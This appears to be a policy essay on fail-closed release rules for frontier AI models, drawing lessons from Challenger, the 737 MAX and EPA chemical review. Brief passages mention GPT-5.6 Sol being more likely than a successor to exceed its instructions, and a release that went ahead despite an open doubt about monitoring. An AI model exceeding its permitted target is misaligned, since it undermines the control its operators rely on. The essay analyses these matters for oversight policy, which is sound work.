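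In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation that include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The proposed wait would start automatically, without anyone having to find a risk first, and would give evaluators ample time for a five-day test. But it covers only a developer's internal AI research, so customers could be using the model from the first day. Anthropic's other proposals would hold back a public release only if the government won in court.

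OpenAI's proposal of 30 November went further by requiring developers to demonstrate their safeguards before each new capability threshold. This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft put it on the government. Of the five proposals, S. 2938 comes closest to this, but a developer could satisfy it with any test result. The effect of OpenAI's proposal would depend heavily on who judged the demonstration, and little would change from the company's current rules if the judge were its own chief executive.

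### An industry body modelled on FINRA

One option is an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that most American brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

FINRA already applies a fail-closed rule to many public share offerings. Brokers may not take part until FINRA says it has no objection to the terms of their pay. An AI body could likewise require a developer to wait for a statement of no objection to its test results before releasing a model. The body could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress could amend a law. Federal supervision might also ease antitrust worries about the meetings that AI companies agreed to under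 the White House accord.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker on independence. FINRA has thousands of member firms, and no single firm can easily control it. A body for frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen important members, each with a commercial interest in how the body treated the others. A member could object to a rival's launch for commercial reasons, or all the members could agree to be lenient with one another. Congress would need to give the supervising agency the power to overrule the body in either case.

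### Would federal law replace state law?

Supporters of federal rules are most divided over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down.

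The bill introduced in July has no three-year limit, but it is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

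This clause would expressly bar states from requiring developers to obtain certification or other approval before release, where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not set up a fail-closed system in which an outside body had to approve each model. A simple ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the ones California and New York dropped, might survive, because it does not clearly fall into any of the three areas. As introduced, the bill would not create a federal approval requirement to replace state ones.

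Technology companies argue that different rules in each state are costly. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is little help in judging the cost of a few frontier-model laws that already resemble one another.

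Opponents of overriding state AI laws doubt that the federal government will replace them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested each attempt by the executive branch to override these laws without an act of Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has also been wary of overriding them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

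On 19 November Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. State laws that protect people better than the act would stand, and the act would override weaker ones. A state could then add its own hold on releases, though someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other a stricter audit. Trahan had not released the new text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

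### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by 18 November and was awaiting Trahan's rewrite. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the session. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and appears to still be there. The Senate negotiators had not introduced their bill, and Anthropic's draft had no announced sponsor.

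Bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda, Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee, and Lieu will join the House leadership. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House with a proposal for federal safety standards that independent experts would verify.

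President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, because existing powers were enough. If he vetoed one, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Even if all members were present and every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

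## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most of the bills before Congress rely on an official or a judge to stop a dangerous model. Spaceflight and aviation offer evidence of how people use such powers when a safety concern is unresolved and there is a schedule to keep. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger hours after engineers had advised against it, and all seven people aboard died. After a first fatal crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying, and 157 people died in a second crash in March 2019. NASA had to approve each launch, whereas airlines could keep flying the 737 MAX unless the FAA grounded it.

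### Who could stop a shuttle launch

On paper, NASA's rule was fail-closed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes four levels of review. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certificates at Level III, and the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, did so at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review at Level I.

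Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the solid rocket motors in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. NASA listed the seals as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after one seal had failed on an earlier flight and the ring behind it had eroded, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a formal hold, called a launch constraint, on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row before the Challenger accident. Moore and Aldrich knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, although NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II.

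In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the seal problem as closed in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a repair. When the Rogers Commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone entered the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

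### The teleconference of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast for that time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would move into place too slowly to seal the joint when the motor ignited.

At 8:45 p.m., 34 people at three main sites joined a conference call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the 53°F flight, on which hot gas had got past seals in both boosters and left jet-black grease around long arcs of the joints. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the parts himself and that the colder flight had left much more soot. When NASA's people asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Since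 October, he and a colleague had been trying to get test data on how rubber recovers its shape in the cold.

Both sides were arguing over two flights with seal damage, but the better evidence also included flights without any. The Rogers Commission later found seal damage on every launch in air below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. Nobody seems to have made that comparison on the call, though it couldn't have shown how a seal would behave at 27 degrees below NASA's coldest previous launch.

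Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, backed him. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. At that point Thiokol effectively had a veto. Mulloy complained that the company was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

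Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol's people stayed off the line for about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for delay. The managers had some technical grounds for overruling them. In tests, O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them, and the primary seal could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. The managers also expected the secondary seal to hold if the primary failed. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then said that management had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and one other executive agreed to launch.

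At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Thiokol conceded that the data on the effects of cold were inconclusive. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Half an hour later, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the seals were a Level III matter that Level III had resolved, and that no launch criterion was involved. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. and broke up 73 seconds later, after a joint in the right booster failed.

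The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. That is probably right, though the launch director's assurance that he would have waited for 53°F deserves less weight because he gave it after the accident had killed seven people. The record does establish that the rule required approval from people who never learned of the doubt. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to tell Aldrich about it.

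### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its motors were ready. Lund testified that the burden of proof was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He couldn't, and he realised only days later that he had accepted the wrong task. Boisjoly described the meeting the same way. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that nobody could have proved that the cold would make all the seals fail, because five of them survived even the fatal launch.

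Mulloy and Mason disputed this account. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

When the commission itself criticized NASA for demanding proof of danger, it was addressing a separate problem, ice on the launch pad, which did not cause the accident. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that flying was safe, because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines lit. Aldrich did not take this as an objection. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, later said he had never used the words "no-go" but had said that the company could not prove the launch safe, and that NASA normally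 asked for such proof. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous but still considered NASA's decision to launch questionable.

Rockwell's wording is close to that of the evaluator in the invented case, who "cannot rule out" serious harm. Her statement is enough to hold a release only if the developer has to show that the model is safe. NASA's written procedure did not change in the week before 27 January, but a few hours of pressure reversed how the people on the call understood it. A company that wants a fail-closed rule to hold under pressure the night before a launch should therefore have its evaluators record either "release" or "do not release," and treat any other answer as "do not release."

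### When damage becomes routine

The commission heavily blamed individual managers. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes its conclusion that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the danger came from the risks people had learned to accept over years of following them. Engineers would find unexpected damage, analyse it, judge it tolerable and fly again. Each safe return then made the same damage look more normal. She called this the normalization of deviance.

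Much of the commission's evidence fits her account. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of seal erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a repair. Aldrich later found that the booster project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so his office's system for tracking anomalies never flagged it. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures.

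Her account fits less well with Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint to Level II, which did break a rule. But the violation may not have been deliberate, and by January 1986 the waivers had become routine.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If managers hid a danger they understood, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them or protecting engineers who speak up. If Vaughan is right, honest replacements would have gradually accepted the same danger, and each new waiver needed approval from someone with no stake in the earlier ones. AI developers could come to accept risks in a similar way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while it was still investigating a doubt about its monitoring, and a year without incident would make that doubt easier to accept in the next model.

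### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what the FAA did next. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA.

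The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly, and the Lion Air pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before they crashed. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know the system existed.

Airlines could not carry passengers in the aircraft until the FAA certified it in March 2017. After that, they could fly it until the FAA acted to stop them. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The stabilizer is the part of the tail that controls the pitch of the nose. FAA officials deleted "MCAS" from the draft because they thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency. The FAA had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software, and expected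 the new version by July 2019.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. They projected that, even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years would have more than 15 fatal crashes, about one every two years, and more than 2,900 deaths. Gizmodo quotes a total of 2,920.9 deaths from the worksheet and gives a service life of 30 to 45 years.

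The decimal point overstates the precision of the result, which depended on a guess about how pilots would respond. The staff assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that they allowed crews ten seconds to do so. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the outcome as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA about this.

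An FAA board in Seattle reviewed the estimate on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying. A year later, the FAA said it had used the analysis to validate its directive to pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the agency had "rolled the dice" with the public's safety.

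### Why 15 crashes did not ground the fleet

A rough calculation shows how a forecast of 15 crashes could support a decision to keep flying. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019. If that many had flown for the eight months until the expected repair, they would have flown for about 258 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash would have been about 3 percent. An official could have considered that risk tolerable for a short period, especially if grounding the fleet would have disrupted dozens of airlines.

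If 10 crews in 100 failed to respond correctly, instead of one, the chance over those eight months would rise to roughly one in four. The FAA had some reason to suspect that its figure was too low. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the fleet had about 240 aircraft and had been in service for 17 months, so it had flown for less than 350 aircraft-years. One crash in that time is far more frequent than one in 9,600, although a single crash is a poor basis for calculating a rate, and the directive was supposed to make another less likely.

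Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the number of people at risk. Halting deliveries until the new software was ready would have disrupted airlines less than a grounding. It would have been a partial hold, comparable to limiting an AI model to its existing customers.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. He confirmed that the agency had decided the redesign could wait, and defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. The FAA declined to tell the committee which of its senior officials had known about the estimate. As at NASA, the most alarming analysis may never have reached the most senior officials, although here the agency that produced it could have grounded the fleet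 itself.

### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, which brought the death toll for the two crashes to 346.

The next day the FAA told other countries that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or act. By 12 March, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft anyway. At 6:10 that evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that the agency's review gave it "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage which indicated that the wing flaps were up, the only position in which MCAS operated. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m., and the order was still in force when the committee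 published its report 18 months later.

The foreign regulators appear to have had no better evidence than the FAA. They treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as reason enough to ground it, while the FAA waited for signs of a common cause. Nobody died because of the FAA's three-day delay. The decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash was the one that mattered, and few if any regulators elsewhere seem to have chosen differently.

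A Commerce Secretary with the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act could be in much the same position as the FAA in December 2018, with an expert's estimate and full authority to act on it. The FAA's experience suggests that such an official may look for a measure short of a halt, such as a warning to users, and then treat the problem as under control until it is fixed.

### Limits of the comparisons

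Neither decision closely resembles the release of an AI model. NASA knew fairly well what it would lose by postponing a launch. Early in the evening, Thiokol's engineers thought waiting until noon or the afternoon might be enough, though the 53°F limit could have required a much longer wait. A developer that holds back a model can't predict its losses as easily, because they depend on what competitors release in the meantime.

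FAA staff also had accident statistics and could count aircraft, flying time and crashes, while a new frontier model has no accident record of its own. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the weakest number in the FAA's estimate was a prediction of how people would behave under stress. An AI developer makes the same kind of guess when it estimates how many users will find a way around its safeguards.

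A more serious problem is that these cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Launches postponed over harmless faults don't get presidential commissions. NASA postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, and nobody investigated whether it could have flown safely that day. Six shuttles flew under Mulloy's waivers and came back. Rockwell's worry about the ice was reasonable, but NASA overrode it and the ice did no known damage.

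Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers raise 200 concerns before launches and that ten are about faults that would destroy the vehicle. Holding every launch until someone settles the concern would prevent ten disasters and cause 190 delays that turn out to be needless. If the launches go ahead instead, someone who reads only the accident reports will find ten ignored warnings and no needless delays, and will conclude that every warning deserves a hold. That may still be the right policy if the disasters are bad enough and the delays short enough, but the accident reports alone can't show it.

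The people on the Thiokol call made a similar mistake when they compared two damaged flights and left out the undamaged ones. AI developers could avoid it by recording every safety concern that staff or evaluators raise before a release, including whether each concern delayed the release and what later tests found.

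## US review of new chemicals before and after 2016

US regulation of new chemicals has left a record of thousands of routine decisions, whereas accident reports leave out the warnings that came to nothing. It also comes close to a before-and-after test of changing the default from allowing production to blocking it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency had acted to prevent it. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait until EPA decides. EPA now restricts far more chemicals, misses most of its deadlines and receives far fewer notices, though the new default explains only part of these changes.

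### The old rule

Before 2016, a company that submitted a new chemical for EPA review could start production if the agency did not act. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a risk determination on about 20 percent of submissions. It "dropped" the rest from review, and the companies could go ahead. For some substances, the U.S. Code required EPA to publish its reasons for not acting, but the company could still start production.

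The old law covered unresolved concerns in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011). EPA could propose an order limiting or banning a chemical if the agency had too little information to evaluate it and found either that it might present an unreasonable risk or that companies would make it in large quantities and expose people or the environment to it. If the company filed specific objections, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction. Anthropic's draft bill would put the Commerce Department in a similar position with AI models.

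### Section 5 since 2016

The amended section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2016), still starts with a notice from the company and a 90-day review, which EPA can extend by up to 90 days. EPA must then make one of five determinations:

- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The company may start production.
- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. EPA must restrict or ban it.
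- The chemical may present an unreasonable risk. EPA must issue an order.
- Companies will make the chemical in substantial quantities, with substantial exposure or release. EPA must issue an order.
- EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation. EPA must issue an order.

Under the last of these, EPA can act on doubt alone and no longer needs to suspect a particular danger. The order must limit the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. EPA can therefore allow production with conditions, such as protective equipment for workers, or forbid it until the company has done more tests.

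If EPA misses the deadline, the company still can't start making the chemical. EPA must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay, and must still make a determination. Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016), a missed deadline does not withdraw the company's notice or relieve either side of its duties. The refund gives EPA a reason to hurry, but it also takes money from an agency that may be late because it has too few staff.

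In the invented case, the evaluator's five time-outs would probably count as too little information. An official applying this rule could let the developer release the model on Thursday to a few vetted security firms and require the five-day test before any wider release. If the official did nothing, the developer could not release the model to anyone on Thursday.

### More restrictions and fewer notices

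EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and the agency's later figures allow a rough comparison. The years are US fiscal years, which begin in October.

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices per year | 628 (2013–2015) | 180 (2020–2024) |
| Requests for low-volume exemptions per year | About 410 (2013–2015) | 241 (2020–2024) |
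| Restrictions on new chemicals | 98 consent orders, 5% of notices filed (2013–2015) | 1,039 chemicals restricted or blocked, 45% of completed reviews (June 2016–June 2025) |
| Withdrawals | 171 in the face of EPA action, 9% of notices filed (2013–2015) | 473 for any reason, 21% of completed reviews (June 2016–June 2025) |
| Reported production starts per year | 355 (2013–2015) | 126 (2020–2024) |

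Restrictions rose, but less than they appear to in the table. From 2013 to 2015, EPA also issued 383 rules on chemicals it had reviewed without imposing an order, requiring companies to notify it before using them in new ways. The earlier count of withdrawals also leaves out companies that withdrew for commercial reasons.

EPA has rarely used the new default to keep a chemical off the market permanently. Of the 2,299 reviews it had completed by July 2025, 787 ended without restrictions and 1,016 ended with restrictions that still let the company go ahead. Only 23 ended with EPA banning the chemical or blocking it until the company did more tests, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those decisions in March 2024.

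Low-volume exemptions cover chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year and have a 30-day review. Requests for these exemptions fell by about 40 percent, but they should have risen if companies had simply switched from full notices to exemptions. Some companies therefore probably developed fewer new chemicals or launched them elsewhere.

### Most reviews run late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. No equivalent figure exists for the old system, under which EPA could drop most reviews.

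In July 2025 EPA had 436 notices pending and had completed 104 reviews in the previous nine months. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken about three years even with no new notices. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), an industry tracker, listed 453 pending chemicals on 28 May 2026. EPA had held 416 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year. Including exemption requests, the backlog was 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

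EPA's main explanation is a shortage of staff. It told GAO that a 2021 assessment of its hiring needs was already out of date, and it had no long-term plan for recruiting. It also could not provide consistent staff counts for the years before 2021, so it is hard to compare the number of reviewers before and after the amendment. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the responsible division did not follow seven of 13 key management practices, so a lack of money may not be the whole problem.

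Staffing may have worsened since then. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). EPA has moved some research staff to the chemicals office to help with the backlog. EPA's power to charge companies for reviews was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress extended it only to 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

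Companies cause some of the delay. In July 2025, 145 of the 436 notices were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. EPA also often has to redo an assessment because a company changes its plans, for example by increasing the amount it intends to make. In the first half of fiscal 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments EPA completed were repeats or additions of this kind. The Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, made the same point in *Industry is Scapegoating EPA for New Chemical Review Delays* (2023), estimating that about a third of the cases then with EPA were under revision.

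### What companies say they lost

GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers that had filed notices between October 2021 and April 2024, and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, ten said it had cost them money, and four said it had harmed innovation. Six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over competing new ones. GAO did not independently check all of these claims and warned that the sample does not represent the industry.

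In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association, 82 percent of respondents said they had lost business because of long reviews, and 70 percent said they had cancelled projects. Two-thirds said delays affected their decisions about whether to manufacture in the United States. These figures may overstate the problem, because SOCMA published the survey while asking Congress to change the law, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. Still, some production plausibly moved abroad, since it is hard for a company to finance a factory without knowing to within a year or two when it may open.

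However, some delayed chemicals would probably not have gone into production anyway. From 2013 to 2015, when companies could start production if EPA took no action, they filed 1,883 premanufacture notices but reported only 1,065 production starts. They apparently abandoned or postponed many chemicals for their own reasons.

The advantage for existing chemicals is also a public-health problem. Most of the more than 86,000 chemicals on EPA's list have never been evaluated for serious risks. While a company waits to sell a safer substitute, the older product faces no competition from it. Nearly half of SOCMA's respondents said delays were slowing the development of alternatives to PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals," and of other advanced materials.

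### Pressure on the reviewers

Public-health groups worry that a long queue leads officials to approve chemicals too easily. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents EPA whistleblowers, alleges that managers and senior staff altered risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. If so, the EPA still formally followed the fail-closed rule, but the evidence behind its decisions became less reliable. Under the old rule, a manager who wanted a chemical on the market could let 90 days pass, but now needs a favourable determination and so has more reason to press the scientist who writes the assessment.

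Republicans in both houses of Congress released draft bills in early 2026 that would speed up reviews. The New Lede's *EPA official touts controversial TSCA reforms* reports that the House draft would let EPA fast-track chemicals that certain other countries have approved. Douglas Troutman, a former industry lobbyist who now runs EPA's chemicals office, supports the changes and blames the Biden administration for the backlog. Tracey Woodruff, a public-health researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, called the changes an industry wish list. In August, over 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

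The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* reports that Freedhoff supported some ways of streamlining reviews but warned that the Senate draft would let some chemicals reach the market without any EPA review. That would restore the old default for those chemicals. In November, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Congress might still renew EPA's fees before the end of the year but was unlikely to make more substantive changes.

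### How much of this did the default cause?

The 2016 amendment changed several things at once. It required EPA to decide every case, which EPA calculates increased its workload about fivefold. It also took effect the day the president signed it, when several hundred chemicals were already in review, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). With so many more decisions to make and no time to prepare, EPA would have fallen behind whether the default was to block a chemical or to allow it.

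The amended law also changed the criteria. EPA must consider "reasonably foreseen" uses of a chemical as well as those the company intends, and must act if the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, argued that this wording is ambiguous and leads EPA to restrict even biodegradable substances that it lists elsewhere as safer ingredients.

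EPA's figures are the best reason to doubt that the default determines how strict a regulator will be. Under the same default, the share of completed reviews that ended without restrictions fell from 66 percent in fiscal 2019 to 14 percent in fiscal 2023. Between those years, a new administration took office and EPA changed how it applied the law. In the first half of 2026, under another administration, EPA found only 13 chemicals and microorganisms unlikely to present an unreasonable risk and imposed orders in all the other cases it decided.

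The default's own effect is clearest when a review is late. If EPA's silence still counted as permission, companies could have started making most of these chemicals on day 91, without restrictions. EPA would presumably have adapted by concentrating on the most worrying chemicals and dropping its reviews of the rest, as it did before 2016, but the new default removed that option. The company now loses sales when a review is slow, instead of the public being exposed to a chemical that nobody has properly assessed.

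### Applying this to AI models

An AI regulator would have far fewer cases than EPA, which received 434 notices and exemption requests in fiscal 2024. A handful of developers release perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year, and those models cost so much to train that a fee covering a thorough review would add little to the total. But each review might be harder, because EPA can often estimate a new chemical's effects from similar substances, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

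AI models also go out of date much faster than chemicals. A chemical can sell for decades, so a company may still profit from it after a year's delay. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best public model for 75 days before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. A review that took the full 90 days TSCA allows would have lasted longer than that, and a delay of a year or more, which many chemicals now face, would amount to a ban. A fail-closed rule for models would therefore need enough reviewers in place before it took effect, and some arrangement for models already in development.

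Restricted permission is probably the most useful part of section 5 for AI. It gives an official who lacks information an option between blocking a model and allowing its unrestricted release. EPA has used this option about 44 times as often as it has blocked a chemical. The order could limit who has access to a hosted model until the developer finishes a particular test, but this would not work for published weights.

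Delaying a new model can also leave a worse one in use, just as delaying a new chemical can. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra kept to its permitted target far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that result held outside the test, a long review of Astra would have kept customers on Sol, which was more likely to exceed its instructions. A reviewer would have to weigh this against Astra's greater ability to carry out cyberattacks.

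Reviewers of AI models would have fewer cases, but they would still be exposed to the pressure that PEER describes. A chemical company waiting for EPA is one of several hundred, whereas much of an AI developer's revenue might depend on a single decision, and the developer could complain directly to the White House.

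## When holding a release is worth the delay

The EPA's fail-closed rule keeps unassessed chemicals off the market, but many of its reviews take more than a year. Holding back an AI model involves the same trade-off, because a hold may prevent serious harm but hurts the developer and its customers every day it lasts. A short calculation shows how likely a concern has to be before a hold is justified. Its figures are hypothetical.

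### A break-even calculation

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the concern is real.
- *L* is the loss if it is real and the developer releases the model anyway.
- *s* is the share of that loss that someone could still avert by acting after the release.
- *d* is the chance that a review catches a real hazard.
- *c* is the cost of each day of delay.
- *T* is the number of days until someone decides.

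On average, a hold prevents a loss of *d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) and costs *c* × *T*. It is worth imposing when

*d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) > *c* × *T*

Suppose the review always catches a real hazard (*d* = 1), later action would avert half the loss (*s* = 0.5), and each day of delay costs $5 million. If the decision takes 45 days, the longest a provisional order can last under the FRONTIER Act, the hold costs $225 million. If the hazard would cause a loss of $1 billion, the hold saves $500 million when the concern is real, so it is worth the delay only if the chance that the concern is real is above 45 percent. For a loss of $100 billion, the chance only needs to be above 0.45 percent.

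Both figures halve, to 22.5 and 0.225 percent, if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can then withdraw the model (*s* = 0). For a hosted model, *s* depends on how quickly people notice the harm and act on it. Evidence from drug withdrawals is some reason not to set *s* too high. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* found that, for newer drugs, the first report of a death came sooner after launch, but the time from that report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten.

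*L* should count only the harm that the new model adds. If attackers can already cause the same harm with models on the market, as the launch team in the invented case argued, *L* is close to zero and a hold achieves little. The safety officer should check this first.

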